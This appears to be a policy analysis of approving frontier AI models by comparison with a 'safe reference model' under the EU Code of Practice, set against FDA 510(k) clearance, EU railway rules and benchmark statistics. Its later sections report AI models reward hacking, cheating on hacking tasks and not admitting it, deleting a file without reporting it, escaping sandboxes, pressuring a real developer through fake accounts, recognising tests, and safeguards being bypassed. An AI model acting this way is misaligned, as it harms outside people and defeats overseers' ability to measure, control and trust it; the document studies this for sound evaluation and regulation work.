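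The court could grant a remedy only against the National Park Authority, because Wealden had missed the six-week deadline for challenging Lewes's adoption of the plan. The park's share of the 190 vehicles was 49. Adding those to Wealden's 950 gives 999, just below the threshold, while adding Lewes's 141 to Wealden's 950 gives 1,091, which exceeds it without the park's traffic. Either way, the park's traffic did not cause the breach. Jay agreed but held that the Habitats Directive does not depend on such fine distinctions about causation. He added up all three contributions and quashed two of the plan's policies within the National Park.

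The court found that the authorities had to look into whether the traffic would damage the heath, but it did not find that it would. Mid Sussex District Council, a nearby authority, says thresholds can still be used, but traffic from other plans must count towards them.

### The argument about AI models

Alaga and Chen similarly argue in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that each AI model can look safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

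In the water pump example, an attack has a 4% chance of success with the best existing model. If companies may release any model that adds no more than one percentage point, the next model can raise the chance to 5%, and the one after that to 6%. After twelve such releases the chance is 16%, though every company has truthfully reported a marginal risk of one point. If the rule instead allowed an increase of up to three points over the 2% chance that 2023 technology gave, the model at 5% would be acceptable but the one at 6% would not.

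Here the risk grows by the same number of points each time. If each release instead raises the risk by the same percentage, the risk grows exponentially. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to this. It particularly opposes basing open-weight release decisions on a comparison with the company's previous open-weight model.

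The baseline can rise even before anyone releases a new model. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has measured the total risk over a series of releases. It doesn't have to rise, since the town could replace its pump controls and companies retire old models. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better defences then reduce it by 5%, the risk after twelve rounds is about 3% lower than at the start. But a company that measures only the latest increase can't tell whether defences are offsetting the increases. It would have to estimate the absolute risk or compare its model with a fixed baseline.

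### How much drift the Code allows

On the stricter reading of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a model that passed only by comparison can't become a reference. That would rule out a chain of twelve comparisons, because each increase would be measured from a model that went through the full process or was released before the Code. The reference can still become more dangerous over time. When a new flagship is too capable to pass by comparison, the company assesses it in full, with outside evaluators if it can find them, and may then use it as the next reference. Appendix 2 sets no upper limit on how dangerous a reference can become, so the limit has to come from the full assessment.

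Appendix 2 also doesn't expressly require a company that disregards minor increases in capabilities to check whether several of them add up to a material one. A company could therefore make the same mistake as the consultants who considered the 190 vehicles in isolation.

The safety margin helps, because it makes the company allow for errors in its measurements. In the drug simulations, ignoring uncertainty about the comparator roughly tripled the worst rate of failure. But if the company does compare models in a chain, the errors build up. When they are independent and of similar size:

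error after n comparisons = error of one comparison × √n

If one comparison is accurate to within 2 points, a chain of nine is accurate only to within 6, so a margin wide enough for the first comparison would be much too narrow for the ninth. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide" margin, and a careful company would take that to mean a wider margin for a longer chain.

The acceptance criteria offer the best protection against drift because they apply to every model, including similarly safe ones. If a company won't release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a series of small increases in capability must stop before a model gains that ability, just as the series of roads must stop at 40 micrograms.

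However, the company can change its own criteria, whereas a road builder can't change the air quality limit. The company must record what it changed and why in a changelog and send the AI Office each new version of its Framework within five business days, so the Office can see whether the criteria become looser over time. A company has to add higher risk tiers as its models improve, which does no harm if the safeguards required at the lower tiers stay the same. But if it bases its criteria on what rivals' models can do, the limit will rise as those models become more capable.

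None of this covers several models in use at the same time. The Code requires the "overall systemic risk" to be acceptable, but in context this seems to mean all the risks from one model taken together. The glossary also generally counts different versions of a model together. No provision requires a company with five separate models to add up their risks, or requires anyone to add up risks across companies.

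Suppose five companies each accept no more than one successful attack a year on a hospital, and each expects 0.9 a year with its own model. All five meet their criteria, but hospitals can expect 4.5 attacks a year if the attackers are different people. The Code requires companies to consider other models in some ways. For example, it lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of systemic risk. This helps a company judge how dangerous its own model is, but it doesn't produce a total for all five.

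The AI Office receives every signatory's Model Reports, so it is in the best position to estimate a total. This would be much harder than adding 190 to 950, because one company may describe a risk as "moderate" while another gives it a 2% chance per year. A company that hasn't signed the Code also doesn't have to send a Model Report. Two companies may count the same attack if the attacker could use either model, so a simple sum could be too high.

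## How has approval by comparison worked for medical devices and railways?

Since 1976, companies in the United States have been able to sell a new medical device by showing that it is much like an older one. EU railways have a similar rule for changes to their trains, tracks and signals. Researchers have followed tens of thousands of American devices to see how many later failed, which nobody can yet do for AI models that passed the Code's comparison. The railway rule has stricter conditions, some of which would fill gaps in the Code.

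### "Substantial equivalence"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For example, tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*). Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Most Class II devices need only 510(k) clearance. To get it, the manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market.

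*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, sets out the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technology, it passes. If its materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. A hospital pump that runs on a battery instead of mains power could therefore pass, as nearly all devices with new technology do.

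Before 1976, devices generally reached American patients without FDA review, and Congress let these older devices serve as predicates. Expert panels sorted them into classes by type, but nobody assessed each device's safety. Congress meant clearance by comparison to be a "short-term expedient", according to the Institute of Medicine. A device from before 28 May 1976 can still be a predicate, according to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*. Since 1990, the law has also allowed predicates that were themselves cleared by comparison, which makes long chains of comparisons possible.

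The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that clearance shows only that a device is as safe as its predicate, whose safety in many cases nobody had assessed either. The committee recommended that Congress eventually replace the route. It did not believe there was a public health crisis, and thought that doctors' continued use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. But it found that the data on devices after sale were too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, so the lack of a visible crisis was weak evidence that they were safe. The FDA and the industry disagreed with the recommendation, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), and the route is still in use.

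### The ancestors of a hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant in which metal moves against metal. DePuy had not done a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the implant's predicates, their predicates, and so on, and finds 95 devices over more than five decades.

The chain ended with three hip implants from before 1976. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hip implants, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The comparison with the most recent devices in the chain was also weak. Each of the ASR XL's main features resembled one in an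 earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate".

In 2010 a registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and did so worldwide in 2010. The problem extended beyond DePuy. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips, most of them between 2003 and 2010.

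A hip like this belonged to Class III and should have needed a clinical trial. Congress had allowed the FDA to clear such devices by comparison only until the agency either moved them to a lower class or wrote rules requiring full approval. At the end of 2012, 36 years later, the FDA could still clear 19 types of Class III device by comparison. The Code's exception for AI models from before July 2025 has no end date, so it could last just as long.

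Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Half of them had at least 33 ancestors, spread over seven generations on average, and one had 165. These figures are too low, because in 128 cases the FDA's public records did not identify a device's predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how technology can change through a series of clearances, each based on a slightly different predicate. It lists metal-on-metal hips and surgical meshes among the failures that researchers have linked to this drift. The same drift occurs when each AI model becomes the reference for the next.

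### Predicates that companies had recalled

A recalled device can normally still serve as a predicate. A device loses that status only if the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. DePuy's recall was voluntary, so under this rule another company could have cited the ASR XL as the predicate for its own hip implant.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied how much this matters by examining the 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the most serious class of recall, which the FDA uses when a device is likely to cause serious injury or death, although Class I is also the name of the lowest risk class for devices. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its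 own.

That figure covers only devices that failed, so it doesn't show by itself that recalled predicates are dangerous. The researchers therefore also compared devices based on recalled predicates with a matched group of other devices. Those based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later, with a plausible range from 3.6 to 11.4.

The recalled predicate may not have caused the later failure. Some kinds of device may fail dangerously more often than others whatever their predicates, and matching can't remove every such difference. Even so, a recalled predicate is a good warning sign for a regulator that has limited staff and needs to know which applications to check closely.

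*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), a larger study, found a weaker link between recalls of devices and recalls of their predicates. It covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a recall than devices whose predicates had none. The plausible range was wide, from 3 to 16 points, and only 0.8% of devices had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls.

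Recalls were also slightly less common when even the newest predicate was fairly old, possibly because people had had more time to find its faults. If so, age can be an advantage in a reference, as long as somebody has been recording how well it works.

### The case for the route

Clearance by comparison is faster and cheaper than the alternatives. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) contrasts it with the separate procedure for new kinds of low- and medium-risk device, which can be slow and expensive. Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year and fully approved an average of only 31. Requiring a clinical trial for every new wheelchair would be expensive and would probably reveal little.

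Recall rates also appear to favour the route. Dubin and colleagues followed every device from those ten years until the end of 2019:

| Route | Devices | Any recall | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Full premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% |

Recall rates can be even lower within a single field. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices had a recall and 0.3% had a Class I recall.

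These figures don't show that comparison is a better safety check than a trial. Devices that need full approval are more dangerous, and companies and the FDA watch them more closely after sale, so a fault is more likely to lead to a recall. Recalls also depend on hospitals and manufacturers reporting problems, and their reporting is incomplete. A recall rate gives the same weight to a device with a few dozen users as to one with many thousands.

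The route seems to work tolerably for products that can't do much harm. An FDA Law Blog article defending it makes a similarly limited claim, describing comparison as well suited to "moderate risk devices". The Code applies only to AI models with systemic risk, which are closer to Class III devices. The hip implant shows what can happen when a Class III device is cleared through the easier route.

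Full approval also has limits. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through it and found that most features of the devices and their trials had no significant association with later recalls, according to RAPS. They concluded that monitoring after sale is critical. The same is true for AI models, because outside testing before release is valuable but will miss some dangers.

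### Reforms that remain drafts

In 2023 the FDA published three draft guidance documents, on choosing a predicate, on when to provide clinical data, and on evidence for implants. *Medical Device Update* (2023), from the American law firm Venable, describes them as a continuation of the FDA's 2018 proposal to modernise the route.

The first draft, the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, would not bind anyone even in its final form. Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, summarises its advice. A manufacturer should prefer a predicate that:

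- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established methods
- meets or exceeds expectations for safety and performance
- has no known safety problems of certain kinds arising from its use or design
- has had no recall because of its design.

A careful manufacturer would do most of this anyway. Even so, this would have ruled out the three old hip implants at the end of the ASR XL's chain of predicates, if anyone had cited them directly.

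Progress has been slow. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts all three documents on a list headed "under construction". The FDA says this list is for guidance it intends to develop as resources permit and has not placed on either of its two priority lists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

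Guidance could not close the gap completely. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers behind the study of recalled predicates, told Medical Xpress (2023) that Congress would have to act. The gap also affects AI products. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, many with little or no clinical evaluation.

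### The railway's reference system

The EU's railway rule, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), applies to anyone who wants to change the railway system, such as a train operator, track owner or manufacturer. The regulation's term for this party is "the proposer".

The proposer first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. Significance depends on how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily the proposer could monitor and reverse it. The proposer must also consider all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it did not judge significant at the time. Appendix 2 of the Code has no such rule for minor increases in an AI model's capabilities.

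If the change is significant, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do this in three ways: by following recognised technical rules, by estimating the risk directly, or by comparing the new system with a "reference system". A reference system must meet four conditions:

1. Experience of using it has shown that it is acceptably safe, and it "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country where the change will take place.
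2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. Its operating conditions are similar.
4. Its environmental conditions are similar.

Suppose a railway in the Austrian Alps wants to install a type of level-crossing barrier that has worked for fifteen years on a flat line in Denmark. The barrier would do the same job, but the Alpine line has deep snow and steep slopes, so the Danish barrier is not a valid reference. A flat line near Vienna might be able to use it as a reference. If the Viennese barrier had a different motor, the line's operator would have to show that the new barrier was at least as safe as the Danish one, or add safety measures.

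The word "therefore" in the first condition leaves some doubt about whether a good service record is enough to show that a system would still qualify for approval. The safer reading is that the system must also meet today's rules. The word "still" suggests this, and otherwise the second half of the condition would add nothing to the first. On this reading, a barrier from 1965 with a spotless record on a quiet lane would be excluded if it lacked an obstacle detector that the country now requires.

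If the reference is valid, the proposer can treat the risks from the hazards it covers as acceptable and take safety requirements from the older system's records, which saves much of the analysis. An independent assessment body must still examine how the proposer applied the process and the proposer's results. The body can be part of the proposer's organisation if it is independent and competent. It also needs accreditation or official recognition, though this requirement is somewhat looser for changes that other countries need not recognise.

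The assessor can't dictate which of the three methods the proposer uses, and the proposer may reject the assessor's conclusions if it justifies this in writing. The proposer then declares that all identified risks are under control. When the national safety authority authorises a new vehicle, for example, it can demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

### At least as good overall

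The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") involves a broader comparison. Williams and colleagues call it a prominent concept in European transport regulation, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

"Globally" here means overall, so a new system can be worse in one respect if it is better in others. Suppose passengers on an existing metro line suffer ten serious injuries a year, four at the train doors and six in falls from the platform. A new line of the same size, with glass screens along the platforms, would have five injuries at the doors and one from falls. It would pass because it has six injuries in total, although its doors are more dangerous. Appendix 2 of the Code doesn't allow this trade-off. A company must compare the two AI models separately for each systemic risk, so an improvement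 in biological safety can't make up for greater danger from hacking.

GAMAB gets stricter as railways get safer, because each improvement raises the standard for the next line. The same principle would work less well for AI models. If the models on the market became more dangerous, "at least as good as the existing ones" would become easier to satisfy, which is the problem with a post-AI baseline.

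### How the Code compares

| | 510(k) clearance | Railway reference system | Safe reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old products | Admitted, even if nobody ever assessed them | Admitted if proven in use and still fit for approval | Models from before July 2025 admitted without an assessment under the Code |
| After a failure | Keeps its status unless the FDA or a court acts | Can't be a reference if it would no longer qualify for approval | Loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable |
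| Similarity of use | Same intended use | Similar functions, interfaces, operation and environment | No materially different risk scenarios |
| Who verifies | The FDA, before sale | An independent assessor | The company, and later the AI Office if it chooses to |

The Code treats old models much as American law treated old medical devices in 1976, except that a company can't use an old model for comparison if it has reason to think the model is dangerous. Someone proposing a change to a railway needs positive evidence that the old system is safe. If the Code had the same condition, a company would have to check whether it could release the old model today, with its original safeguards, under its current criteria for acceptable risk, and some models from 2024 would probably fail that test.

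The Code clearly handles failures better than the American rule. If a company voluntarily recalled a model for safety reasons, the model would normally lose its status as a reference. But this only works if somebody notices the failure. National registries exposed the ASR XL because they recorded every type of hip implant and how many patients needed a second operation. Databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm but usually can't show how often people used each model without harm, so they don't provide a comparable failure rate.

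The Code also largely avoids the split predicate, since a company must compare its new model with a single version of an older one for each systemic risk. The company could apparently still use one reference model for cyber offence and another for manipulation. If the new model hacks as well as the first and persuades as well as the second, it could talk an employee into revealing a password and then use the password to break in, which neither older model could do well. The company should treat this as a materially different risk scenario, but might miss it if separate teams made the two comparisons.

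The railway rules and the Code differ most on verification. A railway that relies on a reference system does less analysis but still needs an independent assessor, whereas a company that relies on a safe reference model still does its own analysis but no longer needs independent evaluators for that risk. The railway rule seems better, because choosing the reference takes judgement and the proposer can benefit from choosing wrongly. An outsider who checked only that choice and the list of differences between the two models would need much less time than one who tested the new model from scratch.

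The comparison with medical devices is too harsh on the Code in one respect. DePuy could sell its hip by showing that it was equivalent to an existing device, without showing that it was safe, but an AI company must still assess its new model and find the risk acceptable. The Institute of Medicine's main criticism therefore applies only to the loss of outside scrutiny under the Code.

### Service records

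A railway can use an old barrier as a reference because it knows how the barrier has performed over many years. An AI company may replace a model after a few months. This matters a great deal for rare events. If a system has caused no accidents in a given time, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ length of the record

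A ten-year record without an accident therefore rules out rates above 0.3 accidents a year, while a three-month record rules out only rates above 12 a year. An AI model that would help criminals shut down a hospital once a year would probably have a clean record after three months, and its developer could then use it as the reference for the next model.

Experience can be measured by number of uses as well as by length of time. If ten million people ask a chatbot about their health in three months and none comes to serious harm, the rate of such harm is probably below 3 in 10 million. That is a substantial record, provided the company would have heard about the harm. For common uses, an AI model can gather more experience in a week than a level crossing does in a decade. Experience is most lacking for attacks that few people attempt, and for harm that takes longer to appear than the model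 stays on sale.

Past experience is also a poorer guide when people are trying to cause harm. Fifteen good years in Denmark are good evidence about the sixteenth because trains don't adapt to get around a barrier. But people look for ways around an AI model's safeguards, and once one of them publishes a working method, thousands of others can use it the same day.

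## Can two AI models be shown to be equally safe?

Few AI models stay on sale long enough to build a useful service record, so a company that relies on a safe reference model has to compare its own model with it mostly by testing both. At best, tests show that any difference in safety is probably smaller than some stated amount, not that the two models are exactly equally safe. On a benchmark of a few hundred questions, that amount is larger than most people would call negligible.

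### Luck on a 200-question benchmark

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. The questions are only a sample of the tasks a criminal might give the models, and a different 200 would have produced slightly different scores. A standard formula gives the range of true differences that fit the result:

95% interval = measured difference ± 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

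If two models both score 60% on a 200-question benchmark, the interval for the difference between them is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. If the benchmark tests hacking, the new model could be 10 points better at it than the reference model despite the equal scores. The Code allows only a "negligible" margin of error in this comparison, and a test of this size can't confirm that the difference is negligible.

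| Number of questions | 95% interval when both models score 60% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 19 points |
| 200 | ± 10 points |
| 1,000 | ± 4 points |
| 5,000 | ± 2 points |
| 20,000 | ± 1 point |

To halve the error, a company needs four times as many questions. Nobody is likely to write 20,000 good hacking tasks.

The formula gives too wide an interval if both models answer the same questions, because they will usually do worse on the same ones. If the two models' results differ on only 20 of the 200 questions, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way. Running each question several times also helps, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions.

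### A margin chosen in advance

A company may report that it found no significant difference between two models. If it asked each model 200 questions, it could usually report this even if the new model had scored 9 points higher. To show that the new model is no more dangerous, the company has to use the method of a non-inferiority trial in drug research. It first decides how large an increase would be harmless, say 3 points, and then shows that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that figure.

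This takes a much larger test. If the models really are equally good, the company needs about 4,200 questions for an 80% chance of success, or about 870 if the models' results differ on only a tenth of the questions.

The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, if its interval reached 10 points, it could call an increase of 11 harmless. A fixed margin also gives the company a reason to run a large enough test, since a small one can easily show no significant difference without ruling out an increase of 3 points.

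It is less clear why the margin should be 3 points and not 1 or 5. Doctors can estimate how many more patients will die if a drug is slightly weaker, but nobody knows how many more break-ins would follow from 3 extra points on a hacking benchmark. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, those points are six extra tasks, which matter more if they are the six hardest. Even a well-chosen margin doesn't prevent drift over a chain of comparisons, as the drug simulations showed.

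The comparison needs some margin, because without one a model could fail a comparison with itself. If a company ran the same model twice on one benchmark, the second run would have a roughly even chance of scoring higher. With ten benchmarks, the chance that it scored higher on none of them would be about one in a thousand, so the model would almost certainly fail.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

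A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly 100% of them.

If the reference model scores 100%, no new model can score higher, so every new model meets the benchmark condition, however good it is at hacking. Two scores of 99% on 200 questions give a reassuringly narrow confidence interval for the difference, 2 points either way, but the scores are close because the questions are too easy to separate the models. A benchmark so hard that both models score zero also fails to separate them. The Code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, which should exclude ones that are too easy, at least where a harder one exists.

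Cheating can also inflate scores. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1%, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Suppose a reference model passes 50% of the tasks but honestly solves only 10%. A new model that solves 40%, all honestly, would pass the comparison even though it honestly solves four times as many tasks. The company would notice this only by reading the records of the runs.

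### Capability and behaviour

Even a perfect capability benchmark would not measure how a model behaves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of these tests covers "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats at an ordinary task. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

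*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, so a comparison based on capability alone would have suggested that Gemini 3.8 Flash was safer. A less capable model can behave worse, which is why Appendix 2.2 of the Code covers propensities as well as benchmark scores.

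Models in the same family can differ too. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave like another in its family that outsiders have already tested. According to The Decoder, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains a model and "not just raw capability".

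Tests of behaviour reveal large differences well and small ones badly. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, slightly more than Astra. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so the whole gap could come from a single scenario in which Sol cheated 7.5 percentage points more often. AISI ran a larger test of cheating on hacking tasks, with 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives these rates, among others:

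| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Difference from Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 5.0 points | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 3.5 points | −0.4 to 7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 2.3 points | −1.6 to 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | | |

The intervals are rough and assume that every run is independent. Only GPT-5.4 clearly cheated more than Claude Opus 4.7. But if the margin were 3 points, none of the three models could be shown to be "no worse" than Claude, because every interval extends well beyond 3 points.

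Asking the models doesn't help much. AISI found that they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Comparing safeguards

Two products can have identical capabilities and very different risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is available to all users. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research have to apply for access.

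It is hard to tell whether one set of safeguards is as strong as another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as its predecessor's. Both can be true. If the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, the new ones could block 450 and still catch all 50. But the total would also be 450 if they missed 20 of the dangerous requests and blocked 20 more harmless ones instead.

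The answer can also depend on how many times an attacker tries. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get past the safeguards against biological misuse succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and about twice as often, 6.2% of the time, with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once with Astra and a 99.8% chance with Neon, so the two models' safeguards would be about equally weak against that person.

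### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated network and a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

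Later models appear to behave much better. Pogorelec reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. That drop is far too large to be due to chance. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software vulnerabilities, so its greater capability raises risk while its better behaviour lowers it.

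According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's and Anthropic's investigations of the July incident. Either better training or a greater ability to recognise tests could explain the improvement, and the two organisations disagreed about which did.

Suppose two models would each misbehave in 20% of real tasks, but in only 2% of tasks they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises half of the tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 11%. If the newer one recognises 95% of them, its measured rate is 2.9%. The newer model looks almost four times as safe, even though both misbehave equally often in real use.

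Newer models notice tests very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model can consider this without acting on it, so Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal states for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

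These figures suggest that awareness is not the main reason for the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose awareness shaped the choices of Mythos 5 as often as those of Opus 5, and that a model never leaves its sandbox when this happens. An increase in awareness from 32% to 43% would then have reduced the rate only from 39% to about 33%. Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 3.3% in the sandbox test, although it showed less awareness than Mythos 5.2. So training probably caused most of the fall. However, the calculation combines results from different tests, and the 96% suggests that awareness can be far more common in some tests than in others.

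Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A model that believes this may behave worse in a test than it would in an ordinary office. However, Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

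A company can't correct a score for the effect of awareness if it doesn't know whether awareness raises or lowers it, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic estimated neither the direction nor the size of the effect. More realistic tests would help, but they have their own dangers. Because of these dangers, AISI no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of its hacking tests, so nobody can compare a new model with Mythos 5 under quite the same conditions.

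### Judging a rival's model from outside

A company usually can't examine the internal states of a rival's reference model, and it may not get the model's question-by-question results, which it would need for the narrower interval. Testing the model as a customer shows only how the model and its safeguards behave together. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour may not reveal every protective measure behind it, such as those the developer took before release. Different techniques can also protect equally well, so a company can't determine whether the two models are equally safe by checking whether they have the same safeguards.

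Even evaluators that a developer invites depend partly on the developer's help. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified results, based mainly on one task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR also tested an early snapshot of the model, nearly seven weeks before the release.

Outside records can also have gaps. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anyone tracking the Mythos models through AISI's pre-release tests would have no results for that version.

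Companies can reduce these problems by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A tester that runs every model the same way, as Gray Swan does, also makes results easier to compare, although Gray Swan has its own models, called Cygnet. Such a tester still has much less information about a model than its developer does.

### When errors cancel out

Still, comparing two models is usually easier than estimating how dangerous either one is. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case with the example of an organisation that has two people score every application and wants to replace one of them with an AI system. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the organisation can't measure how often either arrangement is wrong. It can still compare them, for example by checking which gives more consistent scores when someone rewords an application without changing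 its meaning.

The method assumes that the existing arrangement carries a tolerable risk. This may be reasonable when the arrangement is a committee that has scored applications for years without a scandal, but when it is an AI model that has been on sale for four months, that assumption is a large part of what the company needs to prove.

Their rule for ranking systems is also strict. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are "incomparable", and the evaluator should say which further tests might settle it. If the ability to find vulnerabilities counts as a danger, Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 are incomparable, because the newer model is better at finding them but stays in its sandbox more often. The Code avoids some of these cases by comparing models separately for each systemic risk.

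As with the two forecasts for the planned road, a comparison is reliable only if the same errors affect both sides about equally. Suppose two models can really solve 50% and 55% of a set of hacking tasks. If the testers underestimate each model by 10 percentage points, they will measure 40% and 45%, and the 5-point difference will still be correct.

But a company has often worked with its older model for months and may have only a few weeks to test the new one. Suppose the old model's true score is 50% and the new one's is 55%. If testers miss 3 points of the old model's ability and 10 points of the new one's, they measure 47% and 45%, so the more capable model looks weaker and passes. This error is particularly worrying because it will tend to favour the new model every time.

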